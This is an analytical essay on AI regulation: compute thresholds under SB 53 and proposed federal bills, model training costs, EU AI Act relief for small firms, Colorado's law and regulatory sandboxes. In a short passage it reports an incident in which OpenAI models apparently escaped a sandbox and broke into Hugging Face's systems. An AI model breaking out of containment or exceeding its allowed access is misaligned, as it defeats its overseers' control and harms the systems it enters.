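When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it approved of exempting start-ups and smaller companies because they are "less likely to develop powerful models". That is true as long as a powerful model takes more computation than a small firm can buy. If a firm can train a dangerous model for a few million dollars, the exemption saves it compliance costs but also leaves the model untested. No threshold fully removes this conflict, because a rule that covers cheap dangerous models must also cover some cheap harmless ones.

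### Why ability and computation come apart

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, for example by cleaning their data or designing models that use fewer parameters per token. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of just under threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, at the chip prices assumed earlier.

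| Time from now | Needed for the same ability, at threefold a year | Needed for the same ability, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP, $210 million | 10^26 FLOP, $210 million |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, $69 million | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, $35 million |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, $23 million | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, $5.8 million |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, $7.7 million | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, $1 million |

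At the faster rate, the computation needed falls tenfold in about 15 months. A small firm would probably take longer, because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

Distillation can cut the computation that counts toward the thresholds much faster, because they don't clearly include the computation used to train the teacher model. A distilled model rarely surpasses its teacher, so any dangerous ability it has usually exists in the teacher already. But if the teacher is closed, publishing the distilled model's weights puts that ability beyond the control of the teacher's developer.

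A model learns to predict text during pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. By May 2026, outside estimates had put three models above 10^26 FLOP, including GPT-4.5 but not o3. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, and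 the index scores come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little. Even so, GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3, which is awkward for a law that uses computation as a sign of danger.

The state laws count the computation spent on reinforcement learning, but they still miss some capable models because reinforcement learning can add more ability per operation than pretraining does.

A model can also do better by using more computation when it answers, either by reasoning at length or by trying many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

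1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 92% for 50 attempts. Repetition suits hacking because the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. The cost falls on whoever runs the model, and none of it counts towards the developer's training total.

### What DeepSeek's reported cost left out

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a capable model that seemed cheap to train. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

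The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report says this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits salaries, the purchase of the chips and, as Casper and colleagues noted, the cost of the R1 model whose outputs helped train V3. If the final run was a tenth of the total cost, as Appenzeller and Perault suggest it can be, V3 cost about $56 million.

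These omissions matter a great deal in judging whether a ten-person start-up could have built V3, but they matter much less legally, because abandoned experiments don't count towards the statutory thresholds. V3 falls below 10^25 FLOP regardless of what DeepSeek spent on the research before it.

R1 shows how little the later stages of training can cost. DeepSeek made it by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. In the original *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), reinforcement learning alone produced an experimental version, R1-Zero, and raised the base model's score on a mathematics contest for American school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7% with no more training. DeepSeek reported in a later version of the paper, in *Nature*, that training R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the reported cost of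 V3. If R1's training used as much computation per chip-hour as V3's, training the base model and then R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

### Kimi K3

In a more recent case, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading closed models at website coding in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters allow a rough estimate of its training computation, if the model resembles earlier ones of the same kind.

DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses about 3.2%. At those shares, K3 would use between 90 billion and 154 billion parameters per token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take between 8 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 30 trillion tokens would take twice as much. Under the same chip assumptions as before, the final run would cost between $17 million and $58 million. These estimates are not Moonshot's and leave out reinforcement learning. But pretraining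 alone would need more than 100 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, so K3 is probably below the American threshold and could be above or below the European one.

The White House science adviser alleged that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to make K3. If so, the computation Moonshot used also understates the total behind K3, because it leaves out what Anthropic used to train Fable.

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows more clearly that computation can be a poor measure of danger. It is far better at hacking than K3 although both use the same base model, so a regulator that looked only at pretraining compute would have seen no difference between them.

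Moonshot and DeepSeek are not small firms in the ordinary sense. Moonshot has wealthy investors, and DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund that could pay for its own computing cluster. Their models show that well-funded companies can build capable models below the thresholds. Any claim that a start-up with $5 million could do the same is still mostly extrapolation.

### Anthropic's disclosure

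On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, so the figure can be compared fairly closely with the state definitions.

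The three state laws therefore do not cover most of a leading company's new models. Under SB 53's definitions, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a company that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties, even if it earned billions.

Anthropic is probably not in that position. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, points out that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses that a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest models, and Anthropic remains a frontier developer because of them. But California would not require a transparency report for a new Anthropic model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway,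 so for now the information would still be available, even though the law would not require it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he cited the July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and said it fell outside regulation because of reliance on the compute threshold.

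Other accounts give a different reason why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials also said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. If the harm test was enough to exclude the incident, a lower compute threshold would not have made OpenAI report it. The disclosure is still good evidence that the 10^26 threshold is too high to cover frontier models, but the incident itself adds little support.

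### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a threshold a tenth as high. Federal rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earned over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Covered companies would have to publish test results and regular risk reports, hire an independent evaluator and run a security programme. The government could block a dangerous model.

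A start-up with $30 million in revenue could train a model using 2 × 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations under that proposal. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, and counting only AI-related revenue would exempt a bank or retailer with a small AI team.

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). David Sacks said on 17 October that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the costs would fall more heavily on smaller developers and that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about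 a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The objection depends on whether the draft kept the revenue and spending tests. The best public evidence that it did is a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino called the draft a translation of the June framework's ideas into legislative language. But he also said it left out some things Anthropic wants, so his description doesn't prove that the draft kept the tests.

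If the tests are in the draft, Sacks is wrong about most start-ups. A firm would have to earn half a billion dollars from AI or spend a billion on research before it had any obligations, and few do. His word "eventually" would be somewhat justified only for companies that grow that large, particularly if nobody raises the dollar amounts with inflation.

If the draft dropped the tests, his case is much stronger. Some start-ups could already afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and more could each year as chips got cheaper, as under the EU's rule. Even then, the draft seems far from covering "most of Silicon Valley", because most start-ups build on models that other companies trained. By the estimates cited earlier, only about fifteen models worldwide were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in May.

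Anthropic's disclosure, which came four days after Sacks's second set of remarks, also weakens his comparison. Some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the gap between the proposed threshold and some leading models is less than tenfold, not a hundredfold.

McCandlish answered the suspicion of self-interest by saying that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so would have more models newly covered. That may be true of the number of models, but the argument is weaker for cost, because Anthropic already does much of the required work and a rival that doesn't would have to pay for all of it. With the revenue and spending tests in place, however, those rivals would be other large companies.

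Safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino replied that the harm threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. He also promised new wording on which state laws the bill would override. KQED blames California's harm threshold for the Hugging Face gap, so a federal law that copied the threshold could cover many more models and still miss a similar break-in.

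### Possible repairs and their cost to a small developer

Legislators need one way to cover large companies whose efficient models fall below the thresholds and another to cover small companies whose models are dangerous. They can cover the large companies at no cost to small developers by considering the company as well as the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a test based on a company's yearly spending, which a company like Anthropic could not escape by training more efficiently.

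The proposed federal FRONTIER Act combines several tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, describes three levels:

- Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP publishes transparency reports and reports incidents.
- One that also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months needs a safety framework, registration and a yearly audit.
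- At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which roughly five companies reach, it must also keep a licensed outside verifier for continuous assessment.

A start-up below the first level pays nothing. But the bill has the same weakness as the state laws. Because the first level depends on 10^26 FLOP alone, a company could avoid the bill entirely by training efficiently.

None of these company tests would help with a dangerous model from a small firm. A capability test could, and California considered one in an early version of SB 1047. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes that version, which also covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A developer could claim an exemption if it determined that its model could not cause massive harm, but it had to send its reasons in writing to a state office.

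Such a test becomes harder on small developers every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 takes about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, or $5.8 million of computing. A clause that reached only the largest companies in 2024 would by now reach a start-up with one successful funding round. Applying it to that start-up is reasonable if the best models of 2024 were close to dangerous, but otherwise wastes money.

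Legislators could instead adjust the computation threshold over time, but they would first have to decide whether it should track a fixed level of ability or the frontier. If an ability stays dangerous however common it becomes, the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient, which would bring more small developers under the rules each year. If society adapts to abilities that have been around for a while, the threshold should follow the frontier and may need to rise when leading developers use more computation. This approach can keep small developers exempt.

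California has made its definition of a covered developer slow to change. In response to opposition, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust it by regulation (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and for its first report it said it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. But the law requires the department to make sure the definition applies to models "at the frontier", so the department has a good reason to consider the new figures anyway.

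A moving threshold costs a start-up little until the rules cover the firm, but it makes planning harder. A firm that starts raising money in January for an autumn training run needs to know which rules will apply. Legislators could publish a schedule of thresholds several years ahead, but they might misjudge the rate of progress.

The remaining option is to screen every capable model lightly and impose full duties only on developers whose models show dangerous abilities. The computing for such a test is cheap. If a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token makes 1,000 attempts at hacking tasks, with a million tokens for each, the test takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about $420 of chip time at the speed assumed earlier, or about $4,200 if the chips run at a tenth of that speed. Staff would cost more, about $12,000 to $30,000 for 80 to 200 hours at Rinehart's consultant rate of $148 an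 hour.

The table compares the repairs for a start-up with $30 million in revenue that has trained one model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that meeting the full duties would take five employees at $250,000 each, because no published estimate gives a usable figure.

| Repair | Cost to the start-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP with no revenue or spending test | About $1.25 million a year, or 4% of revenue | Still misses a model like DeepSeek-V3 |
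| 10^25 FLOP with Anthropic's revenue and spending tests | Nothing | Ignores dangerous models from small firms |
| Spending test for the company alone | Nothing | Ignores dangerous models from small firms |
| Match with 2024's best models | Testing and exemption papers, or full duties | Reaches cheaper models every year |
| Threshold that falls on a schedule | Nothing at first, then full duties | Depends on a forecast of efficiency |
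| Screening for all, full duties for a few | $12,000–$34,000 per model | Can miss abilities that the test does not bring out |

Screening looks best on cost. If 200 small developers each paid $20,000 a year for it, the total would be $4 million, compared with $250 million for full duties. If two of their models were dangerous and the test caught one, finding it would have cost $4 million, far less than the $1 billion of damage that the state laws treat as catastrophic.

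But the $20,000 test is weak, because two to five weeks of work may not reveal an ability that a determined user would find with better prompts, more attempts or further training. An open-weight developer should also test a version retrained on dangerous material, which takes little extra computing but requires expertise in biology or hacking that a small firm is unlikely to have. Those experts are scarce, and 200 firms hiring them separately would pay more in total than one public laboratory testing all 200 models. The government could run that laboratory and still require small developers to have their models tested, but do it for free.

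## Lighter duties for small firms and researchers

The fifteen-person company that sells CV-sorting software makes a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, and no size threshold exempts it. The Act lets small firms meet some duties more simply, and in July 2026 the EU extended part of this relief to somewhat larger firms. Most of the relief shortens paperwork or limits fines. A small firm still has to do the same kinds of testing, data checks and logging as a large one.

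### What the AI Act offers small firms

An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in yearly turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. An SME that makes a high-risk system must, like any other maker, document the system's design, data, tests and risk management. It may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to design and outside certifiers have to accept, but the form must still cover every item on the Act's list.

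The quality management system must be proportionate to the firm's size. SMEs may also meet some parts of this duty in a simplified way, and the Commission must publish guidelines on which parts.

Certifiers must reduce their assessment fees in line with a small firm's size and market. The CV-sorting company does not benefit from this, because it can assess its own product.

The Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher, but whichever is lower for SMEs. The figures for breaking the high-risk rules are €15 million and 3%, so an SME with €5 million in turnover faces a maximum of €150,000 instead of €15 million.

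Small developers of general-purpose models do not get the lower cap on fines. The Commission can fine any of them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with €5 million in turnover could in theory owe three times that amount. Such a fine is unlikely because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

The code of practice for general-purpose models adds little relief for small firms. Under the Act, reporting commitments in such a code must reflect each signatory's size and capacity, and under the code's safety chapter, small signatories can ask the Commission's AI Office for support. But that chapter covers models with systemic risk, which few SMEs can afford to train.

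### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament approved the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. National governments gave their final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July.

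It extends several kinds of relief to small mid-caps, which are firms that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets.

| Relief | SME | Small mid-cap | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 | No |
| Simplified parts of the quality management system | Yes, if it has no partner or linked firms | No | No |
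| Reduced certification fees | Yes | No | No |
| Lower cap on fines for breaking high-risk rules | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 | No |
| Lower cap on fines for banned uses of AI | Yes | No | No |
| Lower cap on fines for general-purpose models | No | No | No |

The amendments also helped some SMEs. Previously, only firms with fewer than ten staff could use the simplified quality management system, so the CV-sorting company was too big to qualify.

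The EU has delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI inside regulated products. It said that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and that this would have made compliance more expensive.

A grace period for existing products moves with those dates. A high-risk product already on sale when the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although products meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A firm that launches CV-sorting software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without complying, while a start-up that launches a rival product in January 2028 has to comply first. The advantage may be brief, since companies often change their AI products.

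The amendments also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators if users could foreseeably get such material out of them without significant technical changes and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Small firms that sell image generators have to build those safeguards too.

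### The savings estimate and its critics

When the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it projected savings of about €297 million to €433 million. According to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. It relied mainly on internal analysis and consultations, including a panel in which 106 SMEs answered in writing. The accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out the savings. Its analysis often builds on the original impact assessment for the AI Act, so the estimate probably shares some of the weaknesses of the 2021 study by Renda and colleagues.

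Extending relief such as simpler documentation to small mid-caps was expected to save at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reported. That estimate looks high. The European Commission's *Progress on simplification* (2025), a factsheet on a separate relief package for growing companies, says 38,000 firms would benefit from that package. If the same firms shared the €225 million, each would save about €5,900 a year, but most of them don't make high-risk AI. If one in ten did, each would have to save about €59,000 a year, compared with the €71,400 that the 2021 study gave as the entire yearly cost of maintaining a quality management system.

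The adopted text probably saves less than the Commission's proposal would have. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duties to promote AI literacy among their staff and to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk despite their use in a listed area. Legislators kept both duties in a lighter form.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. But the KIBV (2026), Germany's AI industry association, describes several of the proposal's measures as "meaningful steps".

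Raposo is largely right about the cost of making a high-risk product, since the main requirements on data, logging, human oversight and accuracy remain. But it is too harsh to call the change to quality management "cosmetic", because it could help any independent firm with 10 to 249 staff. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is no longer classed as high-risk for being a safety component.

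### What the relief is worth to a small firm

Based on the 2021 study's figures, the firm would save roughly €2,400 if the simplified form halved the 150 or so hours spent on record-keeping and user information. That is about 8% of the €29,277 cost of the five basic duties.

Simpler quality management could save a small firm much more than the form, but how much depends on guidelines rather than on the law itself. If the guidelines let a firm manage with half a post instead of a full one, it could save up to about €35,000 of the €71,400 yearly fixed cost, nearly fifteen times as much as the form would save. By the earlier break-even formula, a firm with a 15% profit margin and no variable compliance cost could then break even with about €230,000 less revenue, compared with €16,000 less for the form.

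The delay is worth more than either in the short run. A firm that avoids a €71,400 yearly cost for sixteen months saves about €95,000, provided it had not already hired someone to prepare. This one-time saving supports Raposo's view that the amendments mainly gave firms time.

The lower cap on fines reduces the maximum penalty for breaking the rules, perhaps by too much, but not the cost of complying. For a firm with €5 million in turnover, the maximum fine is €150,000, close to the estimated first-year cost of a quality management system for the CV-sorting company (€134,000 to €191,000). A firm that expected few inspections might prefer to risk the fine. Regulators can also order a product off the market, which is a stronger deterrent.

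### Growing out of the relief, or selling the company

Before July 2026, a firm that outgrew SME status lost all its relief at once. The new category is meant to prevent this "cliff-edge". The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* (2026) uses the same term in discussing a separate law for the same class of firm. The amendments moved one sudden increase in fines and left another in place. The table assumes that each firm's status changes when its turnover crosses the limit.

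| Yearly turnover | Status | Maximum fine, high-risk rules | Maximum fine, banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| €49 million | SME | €1.5 million | €3.4 million |
| €51 million | Small mid-cap | €1.5 million | €35 million |
| €149 million | Small mid-cap | €4.5 million | €35 million |
| €151 million | Larger firm | €15 million | €35 million |

The maximum fine for a high-risk breach now jumps when a firm's turnover reaches €150 million instead of €50 million, and a firm of that size can better afford a lawyer. The maximum fine for banned uses still rises tenfold when a firm stops being an SME. That increase matters more now that the banned uses include some failures to build safeguards into image generators.

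Under the EU's general definition of an SME, a firm changes status only after exceeding the size limits for two years running, so a growing firm usually gets some warning. The AI Act refers to those limits, so regulators will probably apply the two-year rule too, though the wording leaves some doubt.

A takeover ends a firm's small status more abruptly, because the definition adds the buyer's staff and turnover to the firm's own. If a company with 10,000 employees buys the CV-sorting business, the business stops being small even though the same fifteen people work there. The amendments provide no transition period for replacing its simplified procedures. A buyer that already makes medical devices could bring the product under its existing quality management system, but a retailer buying its first AI company would have to build one. Buyers may offer less for a start-up if they expect to redo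 its documents.

The simplified quality management system has an even stricter condition. An SME loses this relief if it has a partner firm, which generally means one with a stake of at least 25%, or a linked firm, such as a parent company or subsidiary. Venture capital funds and universities can usually hold between 25% and 50% without counting as partners. But a start-up could lose the relief by selling 30% of its shares to a car maker, or by setting up a subsidiary to hire staff abroad. The condition stops large groups from splitting off tiny companies to avoid the rules, but it also excludes some firms that really are small.

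### Colorado drops its size exemption

Colorado took a different approach in its 2024 AI Act, which excused deployers (firms that use AI to make important decisions about people) from several duties if they had fewer than 50 employees and met certain conditions. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that abandoned this approach. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

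The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the new law has no exemption for small deployers. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports an exemption for employers with up to 40 staff, but the signed act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not contain one.

The legislature instead made the duties lighter for everyone. It removed the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A developer now mainly has to tell its customers the product's purpose, the kinds of data that went into it, its known limits and any important changes. A deployer must notify people that it uses such a system, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

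Under the 2024 act's exemption, a 20-person lender that uses AI to score borrowers would not have needed a risk management programme, impact assessments or a public statement about its systems. It would still have had to notify applicants, explain refusals and offer a human review. The new law does not require the first three measures of any firm, so the lender loses little from the exemption's removal. A 60-person lender gains more, because the 2024 act would have applied to it in full, and a growing lender no longer takes on extra duties when it hires its fiftieth employee. Small developers also gain, since the old exemption covered only deployers.

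Enforcement will probably be light at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. The state budgeted for less than half of one extra full-time position for enforcement.

### Duties that reach small firms through contracts

A small firm that is exempt from a rule, or entitled to a lighter version, can still have to do most of the work because a large customer requires it. Suppose a five-person company sells a speech-recognition component to a large maker of medical devices. The device maker can't use the simplified form, so it needs full information about the component.

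The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of any AI model, tool or component in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide, and these must be enough for the maker to comply fully with the Act. Since the July amendments, breaches of this duty can be punished by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower for SMEs and small mid-caps. The amount of work a supplier must do therefore depends on its customer's obligations, however small the supplier is.

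A large customer can ask for more than the law requires, such as yearly audits, insurance or a promise to cover its fines. A supplier that gets half its revenue from that customer may have to agree. The supplier can recover some of the cost by giving the same documents to every customer, but answering a different questionnaire from each of ten customers could cost it more than dealing with one regulator.

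The Act offers more protection to a firm when someone else turns its finished AI system into a high-risk one. The firm must normally hand over documents and help with testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system should not be used that way. A start-up selling a general writing assistant could save weeks of work by adding one sentence to its terms of sale.

Colorado instead limits how contracts can shift liability. A contract between a developer and a deployer generally can't make one pay for the other's violations of anti-discrimination law. A bank therefore can't require a small supplier to cover damages for the bank's own discrimination. The bank can still demand detailed test results, because the act doesn't restrict other commercial terms.

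The EU AI Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from its written agreements, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act requires an open-weight developer to have an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on its model, including companies that downloaded the weights without telling anyone. A licence and published documentation might count as the agreement, but the wording is unclear. Nvidia and a university face the same problem, but Nvidia has lawyers to handle it.

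### Where research exemptions stop

University labs benefit little from relief based on size. The legal provider is usually the university, which often has thousands of employees, rather than the small research group. The EU's definition of an SME also excludes most organisations in which public bodies hold a stake of 25% or more. Academic groups therefore depend on the AI Act's two research exemptions.

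One exemption covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use, but not tests in real-world conditions.

A university group can build an exam-scoring system and test it on old, anonymous exam papers without any duties under the Act. If the university then uses the system to grade its students, it has put a high-risk system into service and needs the same documents, procedures and assessment as a company. A trial on current students could end the exemption even earlier, because it could count as a test in real-world conditions. The Act has separate rules for such trials, and groups can also test in regulatory sandboxes.

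Working with a company doesn't by itself end the exemption. If the company later sells the exam-scoring system under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes on the main duties. The university may then have to provide information as a supplier under a written agreement, possibly years after the student who wrote the code has left. A research contract can settle in advance who will keep the records and who will pay for the work.

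A university keeps the exemptions when it publishes a paper but, in the Commission's view, loses them when it releases a general-purpose model's weights, even for free. A laboratory that wants to release such a model has two options. It can choose a research-only licence, which supports the claim that the model exists solely for science, but if a regulator rejects that claim, the licence also rules out the open-source exemption. Or it can choose a fully open licence and qualify for that exemption, but then it would struggle to argue that research is the model's only purpose. Even with the open-source exemption, it would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

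The cost of those two documents should be manageable. Suppose, as an invented example, that they take 80 hours at the 2021 study's wage of €32, and that the university also pays for 20 hours of legal advice at €150 an hour. The total is about €5,600, or 3% of the $210,000 it takes to train a model at the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP. More than half of that total is for legal advice on which rules apply, so clear guidance could save a laboratory more than a shorter form would. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 proposal that researchers and companies needed guidance on both exemptions, particularly for medicines and medical devices, and promised to make that guidance a priority.

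Colorado's act exempts someone who develops and uses a system solely for research, as long as the research doesn't use it to make an important decision about a person. It also exempts the maker of a component that somebody else builds into such a decision-making system without the maker's knowledge. A university that publishes a general language model is therefore unlikely to acquire duties in Colorado because a lender it doesn't know about downloads the model. It is less clear whether a university would be exempt if it published a model specifically for scoring borrowers, since the research exemption doesn't mention giving a system to others.

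## Regulatory sandboxes and what they have achieved

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm develops or tests a product with a regulator's help and some protection from penalties. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one, for financial firms, in 2015, and the EU's AI Act now requires every member state to offer one for AI. A sandbox could give a small firm some of the legal advice it can't afford. But the good evidence that firms benefit comes from finance, and AI sandboxes have so far served very few firms.

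### From application to exit

Two articles of the AI Act set the rules for the EU's AI sandboxes, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*. The European Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/*, adds practical details, which may change in the final version.

Under the draft, a firm can apply with an AI system that is not yet on sale or that it is about to change substantially. The regulator considers whether the firm has a specific legal or practical problem, what other firms and officials could learn from the case, how the project would benefit the public, whether it is mature and economically viable, and how new the system is. The fifteen-person CV-sorting company might do badly on these criteria if its product resembles many others, even though it needs the advice as much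 as anyone.

The regulator must decide within three months. SMEs get priority and pay nothing unless their project causes exceptional costs. The draft would let regulators charge a fee to larger firms, including small mid-caps.

A firm admitted to a sandbox agrees with the regulator on a plan that lists the legal duties to examine, the safeguards and an end date. Officials explain what the law requires and help the firm find and reduce risks. The plan can include a trial in real conditions, such as sorting the CVs of actual applicants.

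Firms in a sandbox must still comply with the AI Act, but they cannot be fined for breaking it if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. The protection covers another law only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the project and gave guidance on it. For the CV-sorting company, protection from GDPR fines could be worth far more than protection from AI Act fines, because the maximum GDPR fine for a firm with €5 million in turnover is over a hundred times higher.

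The firm remains liable for harm to others, so a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejected could still sue. The regulator can also stop a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

At the end, the firm receives an exit report and can ask for written proof of what it did. Regulators and outside certifiers must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent. But under the draft, leaving a sandbox creates no legal presumption that the product complies, and taking part does not amount to approval. The firm can still show a hospital or bank which requirements officials examined. Faster certification helps a maker of medical devices, but not the CV-sorting company, which assesses its own product.

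### The evidence from British finance

The FCA's sandbox grants a financial start-up restricted authorisation to try its product on a limited number of customers for about six months. A case officer helps the firm design the test and complete the paperwork. After the test, the firm submits a report and often applies for permanent authorisation.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses two comparisons to test whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money from investors. It covers the 118 firms that the FCA admitted in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019.

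They first compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later, and found that the earlier firms raised 14% to 15% more capital over the two years after entry. They then compared participants with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and gender of chief executive, and found that participants raised 15.1% more. The average gain was about $700,000, and the probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

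The FCA may admit better firms, which would have raised more money anyway. It selects for real innovation and benefit to consumers, and the four characteristics used to match firms capture neither. The comparison with later entrants largely avoids this bias, because the FCA judged all of those firms good enough to admit. If the quality of the admitted firms explained much of the result, the effect should have been clearly larger in the comparison with outsiders, but it wasn't.

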